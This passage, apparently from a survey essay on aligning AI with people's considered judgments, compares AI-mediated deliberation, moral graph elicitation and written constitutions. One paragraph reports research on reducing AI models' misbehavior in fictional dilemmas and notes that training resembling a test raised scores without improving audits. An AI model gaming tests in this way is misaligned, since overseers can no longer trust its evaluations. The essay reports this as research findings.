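In 75 groups, members compared the AI mediator's statements with a human mediator's and preferred the AI's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were trained and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

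Criticism improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the first 64 to 68 percent of the time. To test whether they did so only because they had put work into writing criticisms, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but some of the new statements ignored them. People ranked the statements that used their criticisms above those that didn't.

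Opinions also converged slightly. The gap between the percentages of a group on the majority and minority sides of a question grew by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch in every five discussions. In about 60 percent of discussions, participants said their view had not changed.

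Some of the evidence counts against conformity as the explanation for the convergence. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, even though they had learned what the others thought. The revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group. Groups also did not move further toward the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way. But a statement presented as the group's opinion might put more pressure on people to conform than four separate opinions do, and no groups held an ordinary conversation for comparison.

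Only 200 of the 5,734 participants came from a sample chosen to represent the UK population. These 200 met online once a week for three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. An AI system trained to follow the majority would therefore give a different answer on asylum after the sessions than before.

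It is unclear how much better the later answer is. Participants had considered other people's reasons, but the sessions left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a normal citizens' assembly, and the mediator does not check facts, so a group that shared a false belief about the asylum system could have kept it throughout. The researchers surveyed people immediately before and after each session, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted.

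A more basic objection comes from Habermas's own theory. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the free communication that makes deliberation valuable, and that Habermas did not want discussions designed to end in consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreement. Such a statement could be useful for training. For example, a group discussing the brother's debt might agree that most members favor one direct conversation first, while some think two years of silence is enough. An AI system could then present both views, which a majority label would not allow.

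Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider how to include many more people. A thousand participants could form 100 groups of ten, and the AI mediator could then combine the groups' statements in stages, though nobody has yet shown that this works. The paper warns that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements, and that the reward model may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI speeds up the mediator's work but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back.

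Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. The respondents had not seen any AI-written statements, and good ones might change some minds. But if skeptics stay away, even a carefully drawn sample will stop being representative.

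### Asking which value is wiser

People who disagree about an answer may still agree about what a good answer should take into account. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses this idea in a method called moral graph elicitation. It defines a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and care about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value in this sense.

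Edelman and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then asked what the chatbot should pay attention to when it answered. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or when the person had lived by it. It wrote the result on a "values card", which the person could edit. They report that some people who first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion ended up with values such as helping the girl consult trusted mentors.

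Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. In a simple form, it gives value $v$ the score

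$$s(v) = b + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{s(u)}{n(u)}$$

where $b$ is a base score that every value gets, the sum covers each value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$. The number 0.85 is a common choice of weight.

Suppose the only arrow from each of three values points to value A, and the only arrow from A points to value D. The first three score $b$, A scores $b + 0.85 \times 3b = 3.55b$, and D scores $b + 0.85 \times 3.55b$, or about $4.02b$. D ranks first, although only one arrow points to it, because it inherits A's support. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for a referral and following the chain of referrals to the best candidate. This makes the ranking sensitive to individual arrows. If one persuasive story leads people to judge D wiser than A, D gains the support of everyone who favored A.

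GPT-4's influence is the main weakness of the method. It wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The graph contained only one small loop, which suggests that participants judged consistently. However, GPT-4 had proposed which value might be wiser than which, so some of the consistency may come from GPT-4 rather than the participants. An easy test would be to show other participants the same stories in reverse. If most of them also judged the reversed change a gain in wisdom, the arrow between the two values would reflect the storytelling more than the values. The method does let anyone trace a winning value back to the people who expressed it and the votes that supported it.

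Two other results have more than one possible explanation. Participants judged values from other questions suitable for their own question about as often as values that came from it (38.3 against 38.2 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply to new situations, but some may simply be vague enough to suit almost any difficult question. They also found that "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top of the ranking as more votes came in. They see this as a sign that the method finds expertise, but it is a single case, and only about 13 people in that group had expressed the value. People with other relevant experience, such as doctors, might favor a different value.

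89 percent of participants said their own value's position in the graph was fair. This is the closest these trials come to testing whether people endorse a result that went against them. But the researchers showed each person one value that others had judged wiser than theirs and one that others had judged less wise, so everyone could see that their value ranked above another. Edelman and colleagues describe the result more broadly, as agreement that the process and its output were fair.

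*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman and colleagues, develops the moral graph into a more general proposal. All three creators of the method are co-authors, so the paper is not independent support for it. It argues that plain-text principles give an AI system too little structure to reason with. A chatbot told to be helpful could respond to a student's take-home exam by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. The paper proposes a fixed format for values that shows what each value is for and how it relates to others, much as grammar constrains sentences without determining their content. It suggests that AI representatives could eventually use moral graphs to negotiate on citizens' behalf when companies' AI systems act too fast for ordinary regulation.

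They describe this approach as still mostly theoretical. A values card is also text that a language model has to interpret, so it should reduce the problem of interpretation but not remove it. To measure the reduction, researchers could train one model on a moral graph and another on a list of principles from the same people, then compare how consistently the two handle new cases.

### Principles in plain text

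Leading developers have mostly written their principles in plain text. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, and its comparisons replace some of the raters' labels. People then apply their considered judgment when they write the list, which raises the question of who should write it.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a trial called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI model and voted on each other's proposals. They used Polis, an online platform that identifies statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree. Anthropic then trained a model on the results, a step the moral graph trial did not reach. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own principles,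 and performed about as well on other tests.

A vote on a one-line statement can be as quick as a rating, and statements that nearly everyone supports may be too vague to apply. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example "The AI should always do the right thing." They also ran two Polis exercises for comparison, and moral graph participants rated their process as more legitimate than Polis participants rated theirs. That could partly be because they enjoyed a personal interview about their values, regardless of the quality of the outcome.

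In 2025, OpenAI took a different approach, asking more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to contested questions. It then compared their views with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some passages where they did not. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence but had no authority, since the company decided which disagreements to act on.

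Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 replaces the earlier list of separate principles with explanations of why its model Claude should behave in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have flawed values. The document sets out the company's considered judgment, which the public might not endorse even if it is careful and well argued.

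In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training of this kind carries over to new situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, then tested how the models themselves acted in fictional dilemmas. Misbehavior fell almost to zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

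These results suggest that teaching a model reasons works better than training it on the cases in a test. Developers who collect considered judgments therefore have a reason to record why people reached a verdict as well as the verdict itself. But a model could learn bad reasons just as thoroughly, so its ability to apply principles to new situations is not evidence that the principles are right.

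### Costs, samples and manipulation

The three research trials took similar amounts of people's time, but differed in whom they included and how someone could distort the results:

| | Individual dialogue | AI mediator | Moral graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per person | 16 to 18 minutes for one topic | About 15 minutes per question | About 15 minutes |
| Participants | 30 people from one university | 5,734 UK residents, 200 of them in a representative sample | 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics |
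| Main way to distort the result | The AI's suggestions | The choice of participants and the AI's drafts | The AI's stories |
| What people said about the result | Some said their definitions had changed | Most preferred the revised statement | 89 percent called their value's position fair |

Blair and colleagues' participants could have labeled about 60 episodes in the time one conversation takes. Considered judgments therefore take too much time to replace ratings one for one. They make more sense when a single judgment, such as a principle or value, can guide many answers. A developer could use deliberation to write a standard, then have raters or an AI model apply it to thousands of answers.

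Once many answers depend on a few judgments, people also have more reason to manipulate them. The AI mediator offers some protection because it combines rankings, while a method based on the strength of people's preferences would reward exaggeration, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values are harder to fake than slogans because people have to draw on choices they have actually made. In their trial, people whose first message sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. But that result only shows how sincere participants felt, and the researchers acknowledge that malicious ones would require other safeguards. For example, a political campaign could easily supply its supporters with suitable personal stories.

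None of the three trials trained an AI system on the results and showed participants how it behaved. Participants endorsed a statement, a definition or a position in a graph, but an assistant built on it could still have surprised them. The ordinary test of a considered judgment is whether people stand by it once they know what it leads to, and no one has yet run that test. Researchers could run it without much difficulty by training a model on a group's results, letting the members use it for a month alongside one trained on their quick ratings, and asking which they would keep.

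### Who decides when people have reflected enough

Every method needs a rule for when to stop. Blair and colleagues designed their system to continue until participants said their definition was stable, but their study allowed only one round of revision to save time. Tessler and colleagues stopped after one round of criticism. In a deliberative poll, the organizers influence which facts people consider by choosing the briefing materials.

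The moral graph involves a stronger decision, since GPT-4 was used to decide whether an answer counted as a value at all. Someone who believes that scripture settles the question of abortion can take part only by restating that belief as something to pay attention to, such as the advice of people with more experience. The restatement may express what they care about, and most participants said that theirs did, but a believer might reasonably object that it leaves out the obedience that mattered most. The filter favors people who can explain their morality without appealing to an authority, even though the researchers say they want to avoid favoring particular values.

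Letting participants decide when they have reflected enough would avoid this problem, but some would stop immediately. Requiring everyone to continue until their answers stop changing would not be neutral either, since people may stop revising because they are tired. Designers have to choose a stopping rule, but they can at least publish it and test whether a different one would have changed the results.

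Revel and Pénigaud argue that the results of AI-assisted deliberation should guide collective decisions without binding them, because a group has no single will that exists independently of the procedure used to find it. An elected government can read a deliberative poll and still decide otherwise. Training a model on the results gives them more force, because the model applies them in every relevant conversation, usually without telling the user that another procedure might have produced a different answer. A developer who accepts this argument would therefore need to repeat the process regularly, let people challenge the results, and leave room for users to disagree with them.
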